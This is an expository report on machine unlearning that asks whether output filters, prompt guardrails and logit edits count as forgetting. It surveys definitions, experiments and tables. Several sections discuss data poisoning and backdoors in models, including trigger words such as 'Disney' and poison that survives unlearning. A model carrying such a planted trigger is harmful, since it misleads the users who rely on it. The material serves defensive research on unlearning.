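# Does output filtering count as machine unlearning?

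## What machine unlearning and output filtering are

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning research that tries to remove the effect of chosen training data from a trained model, preferably without retraining it from scratch. Output filtering is much simpler. A separate component checks an AI system's output before the user sees it, and blocks or changes the output if it contains something unwanted. The filter does not change the model itself. Since the arrival of generative AI, researchers have also studied filters, and several other measures that leave the model unchanged, as forms of unlearning, but whether the term fits them is disputed.

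### Models and the systems around them

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights or parameters. The developer trains it by running an enormous body of text, the training data, through the model. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of training data that include the line "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567". That line changes a great many weights slightly, as does every other line, so no one can point to where it is stored in the model. The developer can't delete it like a row in a database, yet the model may still produce the number when someone asks for it.

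To answer a question, the model runs the text through a long series of calculations with its weights. The intermediate results are its activations. The last calculation gives each token in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A sampler then picks a token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the calculation repeats for the next token. The finished string of tokens is the output. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, write P_θ(y | x) for the probability that a model with weights θ gives the answer y to the input x. This notation helps show what can be changed: θ, x, or what happens to y before it reaches the reader.

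Most people use a model only as part of a larger system, such as ChatGPT. The developer adds instructions that go into every conversation, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and the application itself. Two systems that use the same model can therefore give different answers.

### How the term began and how it widened

The term "machine unlearning" comes from Cao and Yang's 2015 paper about deletion requests, *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. In 2014 the European Union's highest court had recognised a "right to be forgotten", and by October of that year Google had removed 171,183 links from its search results. Removing a link is easy, but Cao and Yang were worried about everything a company computes from a piece of data before the deletion request arrives, which they called the data's lineage. For example, a member of their lab had lent his laptop to a friend,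 who searched for the TV show "Jeopardy!". The lab member kept getting news about the show on his phone even after he deleted the search from his history.

Besides protecting privacy, they wanted to repair models trained on doctored data. An attacker can slip doctored examples into a malware detector's training data, and the owner will then want the detector to forget them. Their unlearning method suits models that depend on the training data only through a few sums. A simple classifier of this kind might store that 40 of 100 malicious programs in its training data contain a certain feature. To forget one of those 40, the owner subtracts it from both counts and gets 39 out of 99, the same result as retraining from scratch without that program. For one JavaScript malware detector, the method took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day.

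That comparison with retraining became the usual standard. The training examples whose effect should be removed are called the forget set, F. The rest of the training data D are the retain set, D \ F. The retrained model is the one the same training procedure would produce from the retain set alone.

Large language models can't be updated by correcting a short list of sums, and retraining one is often prohibitively expensive. Unlearning requests have also changed. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) divides the motives into revoking access to data, such as private or copyrighted text, and correcting a model that has learned something toxic, outdated or dangerous. Requests of the second kind often come with a few examples of a "concept" or a kind of knowledge rather than a definite forget set. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026)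 lists toxic language, knowledge useful for building weapons, hidden backdoors, the Harry Potter books and the styles of particular artists among the things that researchers now propose to unlearn.

Bogen and colleagues attribute the wider meaning of unlearning to a difference between what image classifiers and generative models produce. An image classifier picks from a fixed set of labels, so a change in its training data can at most flip an answer from "cat" to "dog". A generative model can produce almost anything, so its possible outputs became a concern in their own right. Removing the data does not settle that concern, because a model that never trained on Susan's phone number could still produce it from what it has learned about phone numbers in general. Unlearning therefore came to cover two aims, removal and suppression. Removal means eliminating from the weights the effect of training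 data or the knowledge drawn from them. Suppression means making a model or system less likely to output certain content, whatever the weights still hold.

Research on machine unlearning grew quickly. Bogen and colleagues counted 810 papers on unlearning on one preprint server by early December 2024, 428 of them from that year. Of the 790 posted since 2016, only 106 have abstracts that mention the right to be forgotten or the European privacy law that contains it. They treat this count as a lower bound because they did not search the full texts.

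### One question on its way through a system

Suppose Susan asks a developer to make its system forget her phone number, and a user then types "What is Susan's phone number?" The developer could have stepped in at seven points, two of them long before the user typed the question.

The earliest place to intervene is the training data. The developer deletes the line and trains a new model on what remains. This changes the weights and therefore everything the model computes later. It doesn't remove anything the developer failed to identify, such as a second document with the same number in a different format.

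A developer can also change the existing model's weights by training it a little further (fine-tuning) to undo some of what it learned. The best-known method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training objective on the forget set, so that each step makes the original text less probable. Developers often add a second objective on the retain set to protect the model's other abilities. Another method trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about Susan. Both methods change the weights, but Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent as intended for removal and "I don't know" training as intended for suppression. Neither method gives any guarantee about what remains in the model.

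An input filter can stop a question before the model runs. In one version, which *ICCU* (2026) compares with its own method, a second language model receives a list of names and decides whether the question refers to anyone on it. It then refuses or accepts the question, and the base model does not change. This kind of filter checks only the question, which may not name the person. For example, "Who answers at 555-123-4567?" refers to Susan without naming her.

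If the question gets through, the developer can add instructions to the prompt. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, put a short instruction before each question telling the model to answer as if it had never known the Harry Potter books. This changes x but not θ. Liu points out that when the target is obscure, such as a little-known person's address, the developer may have to describe it in the prompt to tell the model not to reveal it, and it can then leak from the prompt.

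The developer can alter the model's activations while it computes an answer. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that steers the activations in a new direction depending on the input. It requires no training, and it changes the model's internal computation for that input without changing the stored weights. The paper calls this unlearning without qualification.

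A developer can filter output at the logits, the last point before words appear, by setting a token's logit to minus infinity. The softmax then gives that token a probability of zero, so the sampler can never pick it. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P., 2026) combines this with a check on whole drafts. The developer keeps both the original model and a version that has undergone unlearning, and the original writes the draft. For each token, the sampler subtracts the log-probability under the unlearned version from that under the original, then averages the differences over the draft. A high average marks content that is likely under the original but not under the unlearned version, such as Susan's number. If the average exceeds a set threshold, the sampler discards the draft, bans its content tokens (except any that occur in the question) and has the original generate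 another. The user therefore reads text from the original model, whose weights are unchanged.

The output filter runs last, after the model has written a draft that may contain the number. It changes only what reaches the user.

Thaker and colleagues classify the added prompt, the input filter and the output filter as guardrails. Guardrails, like the changes to activations and logits, act only while a system is answering, so someone with a copy of the weights could run the model without any of them.

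### How an output filter works

An output filter tests the model's answer and either passes it on or does something else, usually replacing it with a fixed refusal. The test has three common forms.

String matching is the crudest form of output filtering. The developer keeps a list of forbidden strings, and ordinary software searches the text for them. In late 2024, for example, users noticed that the name "David Mayer" made ChatGPT break off its response. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, the cause was a hard-coded filter that acted on the model's output before it reached the user, and the first name on the list was probably Brian Hood. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT had falsely named Hood, an Australian mayor, among those found guilty in a bribery case. His lawyers said he was the one who had alerted the authorities.

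When asked who David Mayer was, ChatGPT began to answer, then deleted the text and displayed an error message, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy, and later that one of its tools had flagged this name by mistake. It fixed the problem for that name, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that several others still triggered the error. The block was part of the consumer apps rather than the models. The programmer Simon Willison, who lists six names blocked in those apps, noted that it did not affect OpenAI's API, the interface through which software developers send text to its models (Willison, 2024).

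The second form replaces the list with a trained classifier, a small model that has learned from labelled examples which texts to block. It can catch a passage about Susan that never names her, if its training examples covered such cases. The third form uses a second language model to judge the draft. The developer writes the test in plain English, and the model answers yes or no.

Thaker and colleagues tested all three on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, using a model that had learned the answers almost word for word. The filters had to block answers about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and let the rest through. The classifier was a language model, Llama-2-7b, with one added layer trained for the task. The judges were GPT-4 and Llama-2-7b without the added layer, which were asked whether the text contained "information about any of these people". In each cell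 below, the first figure is the percentage of forget-set questions that ended in a refusal, and the second is the percentage of retain-set questions that still got a correct answer.

| Filter | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 100 / 100 | 94 / 100 | 92 / 100 |
| Trained classifier | 97 / 99 | 99 / 99 | 97 / 93 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 95 / 99.8 | 97.5 / 99.6 | 92.2 / 99.5 |
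| Llama-2-7b as judge | 82.5 / 75.3 | 99.5 / 9.9 | 92.5 / 21.2 |

When given ten names, the small judge blocked nearly everything, including about nine in ten of the answers it should have passed. String matching did well because almost every question in TOFU concerns one author and contains that author's name. Thaker and colleagues expect string matching to work poorly in general.

An output filter also needs text with enough content to test. When the same researchers turned to a multiple-choice exam on hazardous knowledge, the model output only a single letter, so they had to filter the questions instead. A filter must also contain some description of what it blocks. Bogen and colleagues observe that a filter must be able to recognise Spiderman to stop pictures of him, so the system as a whole still holds a trace of him even if the model doesn't. In Susan's case, a string filter would keep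 her number on file to withhold it.

### The question in dispute

Suppose an output filter works perfectly and no user ever gets Susan's number out of the system. Has the system unlearned the number? Researchers have given four kinds of answer.

On the oldest view, unlearning means producing a model that matches the retrained model, weights included, which a filter does not attempt. A weaker definition compares only outputs, so any method counts, in principle even a filter, if the answers follow the same distribution as the retrained model's. On a third view, no comparison with retraining is needed, and a filter is enough if it reliably keeps the content from users who can reach the model only through its outputs. On the fourth, removal and suppression are separate goals, each legitimate for some purposes, and should have separate names.

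## The view that unlearning means matching a model retrained without the data

The oldest view is that unlearning means producing the same model as retraining without the data. Suppose three people supply the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and the model is their mean. Its one parameter is 5, and it predicts 5 for anyone new. The third person then asks the developer to forget her number. Retraining on 2 and 4 gives 3, and the developer can get the same result from the old model without retraining: (3 × 5 − 9) / 2 = 3.

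Now suppose the developer leaves the model unchanged and adds a filter that refuses every question about the third person. The parameter is still 5. Even if the filter never fails, everyone else who asks for a prediction gets 5, when a model retrained without her would give 3, so every other answer still depends on her record. Someone who knows the other two numbers can even calculate hers from a prediction, since 3 × 5 − 2 − 4 = 9.

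### Exact unlearning

UK Biobank holds genetic and medical records of half a million volunteers, who may withdraw at any time. One such withdrawal notice reached Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), who in *Making AI Forget You* set out what should happen to a model that has already trained on the withdrawn records. Write A for the training procedure, so that A(D) is the model it produces from the training data D. Write U for the unlearning procedure, which starts from that model, the forget set F and the training data. Unlearning is exact if, for every D and every F within it,

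U(A(D), F, D) =ᵈ A(D \ F)

The sign =ᵈ means "has the same distribution as". Ginart and colleagues state the definition for one record at a time. The definition compares distributions because training is partly random. As Triantafillou and colleagues explain, a run depends on its starting weights and on the order of the data, so two runs on the same data end with slightly different weights. Retraining can therefore produce a range of models, some more likely than others. If unlearning had to reproduce one particular set of retrained weights, even retraining would usually fail. Computing the mean involves no randomness, so its distribution is a single value, and the test is whether the parameter is 3.

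Retraining from scratch always meets this standard, so the difficulty is the computation it takes. Linear regression has quick formulas like the shortcut for the mean. Ginart and colleagues added two methods for k-means clustering, which sorts records into k groups around k central points, and these handled deletions over 100 times faster on average than rerunning the usual algorithm. One of them rounds the central points to a grid, so removing a single record seldom moves them. When a deletion request comes in, the method checks whether the rounded points would have been different without the record. It retrains if they would have been, and otherwise leaves the points where they are and updates its stored calculations. An exact method can therefore leave the model's parameters unchanged, provided it has checked that retraining would have produced the same ones.

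Exact unlearning does not guarantee secrecy. Ginart and colleagues point out that even a procedure that publishes its whole dataset could support exact deletion, because after each deletion request it would publish only the remaining data.

For neural networks, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA, a method that reduces the computation needed for retraining. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) describe it in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. The developer splits the training data into shards that do not overlap, trains a separate network on each, and combines their predictions. When someone asks for deletion, the developer removes the record from its shard and retrains that one network from scratch. With ten equal shards, this takes about a tenth of the computation of retraining every network. The other networks were never trained on the record,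 so the combined model has the distribution that the same sharded training would have given on the retain set.

The saving disappears if the forget set is scattered over all the shards. The developer must also have sharded the data before training, so SISA doesn't help with an existing model that was trained on all the data at once. Thudi and colleagues add that even the reduced amount of retraining may be too much for some.

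### Approximate unlearning

A weaker standard allows the two distributions to differ a little. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, call it certified removal. Triantafillou and colleagues credit the version below to Neel and colleagues (2021), and mention Sekhari and colleagues (2021) among those who proposed variations. An unlearning procedure is (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every D, every F and every set R of possible weights,

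Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D \ F) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[A(D \ F) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] + δ

Here Pr[… ∈ R] is the probability that a run ends with weights in R. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities. The number δ is a small allowance, which Guo and colleagues describe as a cap on the chance that this limit fails. Suppose 20% of retraining runs would end in some region R. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, between 18.1% and 22.1% of unlearning runs must end there. Someone who sees only the finished weights then has very little evidence about whether the model ever trained on F. When ε and δ are both zero, the definition becomes exact unlearning.

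Requiring the unlearned weights to be close to the retrained ones would be simpler but isn't enough, as Guo and colleagues show with a linear model that has one weight for each training record. The weight is zero if the record was absent from training and non-zero if it was present. Shrinking the weight almost to zero brings the model very close to the retrained one, but anyone who inspects the weights can still see that the record was there.

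The (ε, δ) definition rules this out. Suppose an unlearning method changes the mean from 5 to 3.01, while retraining always gives 3. If R contains only the value 3, the second inequality becomes 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, which is false for any δ below 1. Guo and colleagues solve this problem by adding noise. Their method makes one correction to the weights (a Newton step, computed from the slope and curvature of the training loss), which brings them close to the retrained weights. A random term added to the loss during training hides the small remaining error. For least-squares regression, the correction is exact and needs no noise.

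These proofs cover linear models with well-behaved losses, so they don't apply to large language models. Guo and colleagues also call certified removal "a very strong notion of removal" and accept that a looser notion may satisfy the data's owner just as well.

A filter does not affect these inequalities, because R is a set of weights and the weights behind a filter are still A(D). They can satisfy the definition only if the forget set had almost no effect on them. For example, training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result, produces models from which a single record needs no further removal, but these models satisfy the definition with or without a filter.

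### The case for reserving the word

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that "machine unlearning" should mean only making a model exactly or approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely specified forget set. They would give other names, such as suppression, editing or alignment, to most of what language model researchers now call unlearning. They class filters as "inference-time interventions" rather than unlearning.

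Supporters of this view argue, in part, that the retrained model gives a fixed point of comparison, whereas other requests to forget depend on somebody's policy. If a developer wants a model to forget how to help with bombs, someone has to decide whether that covers only assembly instructions or a lot of chemistry as well. If the model should forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone has to decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. The training data can't settle such questions. Under the retraining standard, once the forget set is given, training on the remaining data determines what the model should still know.

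Their other argument concerns what they call derived capabilities: skills or behaviours that the forget set helped to produce and that reach beyond its own examples. Triantafillou and colleagues give a measure, from Kulynych and colleagues (2025), that makes this more precise. The cross-influence of a training example i on another example j is

Pr[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ, f from A(D)] − Pr[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ, f from A(D \ {i})]

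This is the probability that a model f gives example j its label yⱼ after training on all the data, minus the same probability after training without example i. A filter on questions about i does not change this difference. In the example of the mean, the third record changes the prediction for everyone else from 3 to 5, and the filter does not apply to those predictions.

Yoon and colleagues consider a developer that trains a model, without permission, on step-by-step mathematics solutions written by another company's model. The developer's model gets better at mathematical reasoning, and the other company demands that the developer make it unlearn the solutions. The developer could have the model refuse every problem in that dataset, and a test made only of those problems would show complete forgetting. But the model would still be better at mathematics because of data it should not have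 had. If a model retrained without the solutions lacks that improvement, the unlearned model must lack it too, even if this makes it less useful. Yoon and colleagues write that a method meant to keep the improvement may be valuable but isn't unlearning.

This seems to me the strongest part of their argument, because the other company objects to the benefit from its data, and refusals don't remove that benefit. However, it is hard to establish how much of a model's skill came from one dataset without retraining, and the example is a thought experiment with no measurements.

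Yoon and colleagues' general definition lets researchers measure the distance to the retrained model in behaviour rather than in weights, as weak unlearning does. A system with a filter could in principle behave as the retrained model would, so this definition alone is not enough to exclude filters as a category.

Triantafillou and colleagues accept the same standard for removing the influence of the specific examples in the forget set, but propose calling this "untraining". They keep "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that those examples represent. They also define this goal by retraining, but the comparison is a model retrained without any example of the concept, including examples missing from the forget set.

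### Poisoned data as a test

Yoon and colleagues' second case is data poisoning, in which an attacker doctors the training data, a concern Cao and Yang had raised earlier. The attacker wants to change how the model behaves on other inputs, so the harm is a derived capability. Retraining without the poisoned data removes the harm, and proper unlearning should too, so researchers can test an unlearning method by measuring whether the harm remains.

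They rely on *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024), which tested eight unlearning methods. The researchers trained models on poisoned data, then gave each method the complete list of poisoned examples as its forget set. Each method could use up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. The models were an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photos in ten categories, and a version of GPT-2 that judged whether film reviews were positive.

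One attack aimed to make the image classifier worse at everything. The table gives the classifier's percentage accuracy on new images after ten passes of unlearning. A classifier retrained without the poison had an accuracy of 89.24%.

| Method | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the poisoned model) | 81.67 | 77.20 | 69.62 |
| More training on the retain set | 87.71 | 87.57 | 86.69 |
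| SCRUB (a student copy learns from the original) | 85.48 | 85.45 | 84.15 |
| More training of the last layers only | 71.20 | 72.69 | 63.80 |
| Last layers retrained from scratch | 49.90 | 50.65 | 43.26 |
| Gradient ascent | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Further training on the retain set came within three points of retraining. The last three methods left the classifier performing worse than it had after poisoning, and gradient ascent left it performing no better than chance.

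The methods ranked differently against other attacks. In one, the attacker wanted the model to get particular images wrong. In another, the attacker wanted the model to give a chosen answer for any review containing a trigger word such as "Disney". More training on the retain set, which had done best in the table, typically failed against such attacks. Gradient ascent helped against targeted poison in the image classifier but not in GPT-2. None of the eight methods worked against every attack.

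Pawelczyk and colleagues also designed a poison that does no harm and only leaves a trace. They added faint random noise to 1.5% of the training examples and kept a record of it. Afterwards they computed, for each of these examples,

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (s‖g‖)

where ξ is the added noise, s is its standard deviation, and g is the direction in which a change to the clean example would raise the model's loss fastest. If the model has never met the noise, I averages zero. If training has left a trace, the average is higher. By this measure none of the methods fully removed the trace. A standard test, which guesses from a low loss that an example was in the training data, had made most of them look successful.

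Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that the poison persists because poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary examples, and in a direction at right angles to the updates from clean data, so more training on clean data does little to move the weights back. They checked this only on simple linear and logistic models.

*MUBox* (2025), an evaluation of unlearning methods for neural networks, reports more encouraging results. On CIFAR-10, all but five of the methods neutralised a backdoor, a visual pattern that triggers a wrong label. Several methods still failed when the attacker had instead swapped labels in the training data. So "fails to remove" is too sweeping a general verdict, and success depends on the attack as well as the method.

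None of these experiments tested a filter, but an output filter could do little about the attack in the table. The poisoned classifier outputs "dog" when it should output "cat", and "dog" is an acceptable output, so there is no forbidden content for a filter to find. The results don't favour fine-tuning over filters as a form of unlearning, though, because most of the methods that change the weights also failed by the retraining standard.

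Poisoning also shows where the standard is too weak. Pawelczyk and colleagues gave every method the full list of poisoned examples, but a real victim may know only some of them. Schoepf and Foster (2024) note in *Potion* that retraining then fails, because the unidentified poison puts the trigger back. In the experiments in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, attackers manipulated 1% of the training data, and retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples did not remove the harm. Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the weights that matter most to the forget set, removed one kind of backdoor when given only 10% of the manipulated examples. The victim was therefore better off with a model that did not match the retrained one. Defenders of the standard can reply that removing a behaviour is a different goal from removing a known set of examples, but then many people who want to repair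 a model want something other than "machine unlearning" in the strict sense.

### Retraining a large model is infeasible

Retraining a large language model is expensive, and the developer may no longer have the original pipeline or full records of the data. A definition that depends on the retrained model may look useless if nobody can produce that model. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) raises a related objection, that the retrained model is either unknown or impossible to audit, and proposes a criterion that an auditor can check from outputs alone.

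Yoon and colleagues answer that a goal can be distinct even if it is hard to reach. They don't expect every researcher to retrain a frontier model. Researchers can use a stand-in and state what it stands in for: a smaller model retrained in full, a checkpoint saved before the forget set entered training, or, if the forget set was added during fine-tuning, a rerun of only that stage without it. If no stand-in is good enough, they can claim non-disclosure instead.

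I think this answers the objection as far as the meaning of the word goes, but a practical problem remains. Developers may learn little from a small retrained model about a capability that appears only in a large one. A developer who accepts the strict definition will often be unable to tell whether a large model has unlearned documents from early in its training.

### The retrained model may invent answers

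A model retrained without Susan's phone number may respond to a request for it with a plausible number that belongs to a stranger. Under the strict definition, a model that has unlearned Susan's number should be just as likely to do this. Always refusing would depart from that definition, although Susan, the stranger and the developer would probably all prefer it.

Yoon and colleagues accept this consequence. Unlearning as they define it concerns the influence of data and does not guarantee true answers. They also accept that a retrained model may still give the right answer because the retain set contains it. A developer who wants the system to decline in either case needs an additional rule about what the system may say.

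The reply is consistent, but it concedes an important limit of unlearning. Someone who asks a company to forget her phone number may care mainly about whether strangers can get it from the system. Unlearning alone won't necessarily prevent that, so even a developer that met the strict standard might want to add a filter.

### Different data can give the same weights

Thudi and colleagues raise the most fundamental objection. Suppose the training data are 4, 5 and 6, and the model is again their mean, so its only parameter is 5. If the developer removes the record 5 and retrains, the mean of 4 and 6 is still 5. The parameter is the same whether or not the model trained on that record, so nobody can tell from it whether the developer deleted anything.

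Neural networks allow something similar. Training usually goes in steps, and each step changes the weights by the average of the updates computed from a small batch of examples. If b is the number of examples in a batch and σ² is the total variance of a single example's update, the probability that a batch's average lies ε or more from its expected value is at most σ²/(bε²). Here ε is a distance between updates. As b grows, nearly all batches give nearly the same update, so one batch can replace another.

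Thudi and colleagues used this to fake a record of training. A developer might try to prove deletion with a log of the weights after each training step and the examples used in it. A checker reruns the steps and accepts the log if the results agree within a small tolerance, which allows for slight differences between hardware. A dishonest developer can forge such a log by finding each step that used the unwanted record, sampling many batches without it, and substituting the one whose update is closest to the original. The forged log omits the record but ends with the model that was trained on it. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, with batches of 1,000, the error left by the substitution was about 10⁻⁶. It stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when the substitutes came from only a sixtieth of the data.

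They conclude that unlearning is well defined only in terms of the algorithm used, and that outsiders must be able to audit it. They also say that this invalidates earlier definitions of approximate unlearning, because a developer could do nothing and still claim to have unlearned the data.

That last step goes further than the example supports. The definitions above apply to a procedure, which has to work for every dataset and every forget set. Doing nothing gives the right answer for 4, 5 and 6 but the wrong one for 2, 4 and 9, so it isn't an unlearning procedure. Thudi and colleagues argue that forging can also reproduce whole distributions of models, but the developer has to select its batches for that purpose, whereas the definitions hold the training procedure fixed. Their argument does show that neither a finished set of weights nor an ordinary training log proves deletion.

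Later work has questioned how practical the forgery is. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) finds that a checker can easily detect current attacks because the forged updates are not close enough to the real ones. According to *The Measure of Deception* (2025), the chance of finding a suitable substitute at random is extremely small unless someone has engineered the data. Both results make forged logs easier to catch, but they don't make it possible to tell from the weights alone whether data was deleted, just as the mean of 4, 5 and 6 is 5 with or without the 5.

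Some researchers have therefore made proof part of unlearning. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) defines an unlearning algorithm as a way to update the model together with a certificate that the update worked. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a developer prove it carried out a computation without revealing the data. It also adds defences against two known ways of forging.

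An auditor who examined an output filter in this way would find no step that changes the weights. The model behind the filter would happen to equal the retrained one for the data 4, 5 and 6 but not for 2, 4 and 9, although the developer had done the same thing in both cases.

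## The view that matching outputs is enough: weak unlearning

A weaker standard compares only the model's outputs with those of the retrained model. In the earlier example of the mean of 2, 4 and 9, suppose the developer keeps the old parameter, 5, and adds a simple output filter that subtracts 2 from every prediction. Everyone now gets 3, as they would from a model retrained without the third person. By the weaker standard the developer has unlearned her number, even though the stored parameter still depends on it.

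### The strong and weak definitions

Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed this standard for classifiers. They had in mind systems such as face recognition, where all the data in one class (the data with one label) may belong to one person. If that person asks for deletion, the developer has to remove the whole class.

Their strong definition is the exact unlearning of the previous section. For the weak definition, let X be a random input, h₀ the classifier that the unlearning procedure produces, and h₁ the retrained classifier. Weak unlearning requires

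h₀(X) =ᵈ h₁(X)

Each side is a list of logits, one for each remaining class. The weights behind them don't matter.

They weakened the definition because the strong version "may currently be out of reach", given our limited understanding of how neural networks represent knowledge. They match the strong definition to an attacker who can inspect the weights, and the weak one to an attacker who can only query the model and read its logits. They concede that a rigorous security guarantee should assume the attacker has access to the weights, but they consider the query-only attacker closer to practice.

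Strong unlearning implies weak unlearning, because a classifier computes its outputs from its weights and the input. If two procedures are equally likely to produce any given set of weights, they are also equally likely to produce any given output. The reverse doesn't hold, as the developer who subtracts 2 shows. The journal version, *Machine unlearning* by Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2022), gives a more blatant example. A company trains a new classifier without the data it was asked to delete, stores it alongside the old one, and answers every query with the new one. This produces perfect outputs even though the company has deleted nothing. They conclude that the weak definition applies only to people acting in good faith. This is a serious restriction, because they also say that a definition should withstand a hostile reading by a party that unlearns only because the law requires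 it.

Another gap in the weak definition is that, read literally, it compares the overall mix of outputs rather than the output for each input. Suppose a retrained classifier sorts equal numbers of cat and dog photos, and its logits for cats mirror those for dogs. A classifier that called every cat a dog and every dog a cat would produce the same mix and pass. In their experiments, Baumhauer and colleagues compare outputs class by class, which would catch the swap.

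### How other researchers use the terms

Later researchers agree that "strong" concerns weights and "weak" concerns outputs, but not on how close the match must be. In the survey *Machine Unlearning*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) treat both as kinds of approximate unlearning, separate from exact unlearning. Strong unlearning makes the distributions of weights approximately alike, while weak unlearning compares only the final activations. A procedure that leaves the distributions of weights slightly different could therefore be strong unlearning for Xu and colleagues but not for Baumhauer and colleagues. According to the survey, the limitation of weak unlearning is that it gives no guarantee about the model's internal parameters.

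*Selective and Collaborative Influence Function for Efficient Recommendation Unlearning* (2023), which deals with systems that recommend products or films, keeps the original requirement of identical distributions. It warns that a weakly unlearned model may still memorise the data and be open to attacks that reconstruct it, but accepts that giving up completeness for speed is sometimes reasonable. In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) call unlearning "strong" when the model is indistinguishable from the retrained one, and observe that most experimenters measure weak unlearning as a practical substitute.

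In this report both terms have their original, exact meaning unless a passage says otherwise.

### Linear filtration

Baumhauer and colleagues also proposed a method, linear filtration, that aims at weak unlearning by filtering a classifier's logits. It suits any classifier whose last layer multiplies a list of features by a matrix. Most of the network turns the input x into features f(x), and the last layer computes the logits

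h(x) = W f(x)

where the matrix W has one row for each class.

The developer starts by running a few examples of every class through the model and averaging the logits. The averages for the k classes become the columns of a k × k matrix A. The developer then builds a second matrix, B, with the average logits that each class should have after unlearning. For the remaining classes these are the old averages without the forgotten class's entry. For the forgotten class the developer has to choose some list of logits, z, because the model will still receive pictures of that class and has to call them something. The filtration matrix is

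F = B A⁻¹

and it turns each column of A into the matching column of B. Multiplying any input's logits by F gives the filtered logits.

Suppose there are three classes, with mean logits (6, 2, 0), (1, 5, 0) and (0, 1, 4), and the developer wants to unlearn the first. The simplest choice is to delete the first entry of (6, 2, 0), which gives z = (2, 0). Baumhauer and colleagues call this the naive method. F then has the rows (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so it removes the first logit and leaves the others unchanged. The softmax turns (2, 0) into probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12.

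They expected these leftover logits to be unnaturally low, so their preferred method, normalisation, raises them to the level of the other classes. The logits left for the second and third classes, (5, 0) and (1, 4), average 2.5, while the forgotten class's, (2, 0), average 1. Normalisation adds the difference, 1.5, to both of the forgotten class's logits, so z = (3.5, 1.5). The filtration matrix now has the rows (0.268, 0.946, 0.013) and (0.268, −0.054, 1.013), to three decimal places. Multiplying (6, 2, 0) by it gives (3.5, 1.5), while (1, 5, 0) still becomes (5, 0) and (0, 1, 4) still becomes (1, 4).

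The probabilities for the forgotten class are again 0.88 and 0.12. Adding the same number c to every logit multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by exp(c), which cancels.

This is true for every input, not just for the averages. Let r be the first row of A⁻¹, and let ℓ be an input's original logits. Since F = B A⁻¹, normalisation deletes the first logit and then adds 1.5 × (r · ℓ) to each of the others. This amount differs between inputs but is the same for all the remaining classes of any one input. For example, if a picture has logits (4, 3, 1), the naive filter gives (3, 1) and the normalised filter gives about (3.92, 1.92). Both give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

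So whether normalisation improves on the naive filter depends on what counts as the output. Someone who receives logits can tell the two filters apart, but someone who receives only probabilities or the most likely label cannot, so at that level either both filters achieve weak unlearning or neither does. Baumhauer and colleagues define weak unlearning on logits, but many services would return only a label.

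### How close the filters came to retraining

To measure how well a filter imitates retraining, Baumhauer and colleagues trained 100 models on all the data and 100 on all the data except the class to be forgotten. They filtered the first 100 and recorded the logits of all 200 on test images. Then they trained a separate program, the attacker, to tell whether logits came from a model that had seen the class. They used 70 models of each kind to train the attacker and the other 30 of each to test it.

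They report the attacker's advantage, 2 × (accuracy − ½), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for an attacker that is always right. The table gives the advantage on images of the forgotten class, with the range over three attack algorithms. The datasets are MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (photos in ten categories) and AT&T Faces (ten photos each of 40 people, four of whom the models had to forget).

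| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | AT&T Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive filter | 0.59–0.64 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.47–0.57 |
| Normalised filter | 0.33–0.44 | 0.09–0.15 | 0.38–0.46 |
| Last layer retrained, the rest fixed | 0.46–0.55 | 0.84–0.95 | 0.98–0.99 |

On CIFAR-10, the best attacker was right about 80% of the time against the naive filter and 57% against the normalised one. Ten images per class were enough to estimate the averages almost as well. The gain was much smaller on faces, the case closest to the one that motivated the method.

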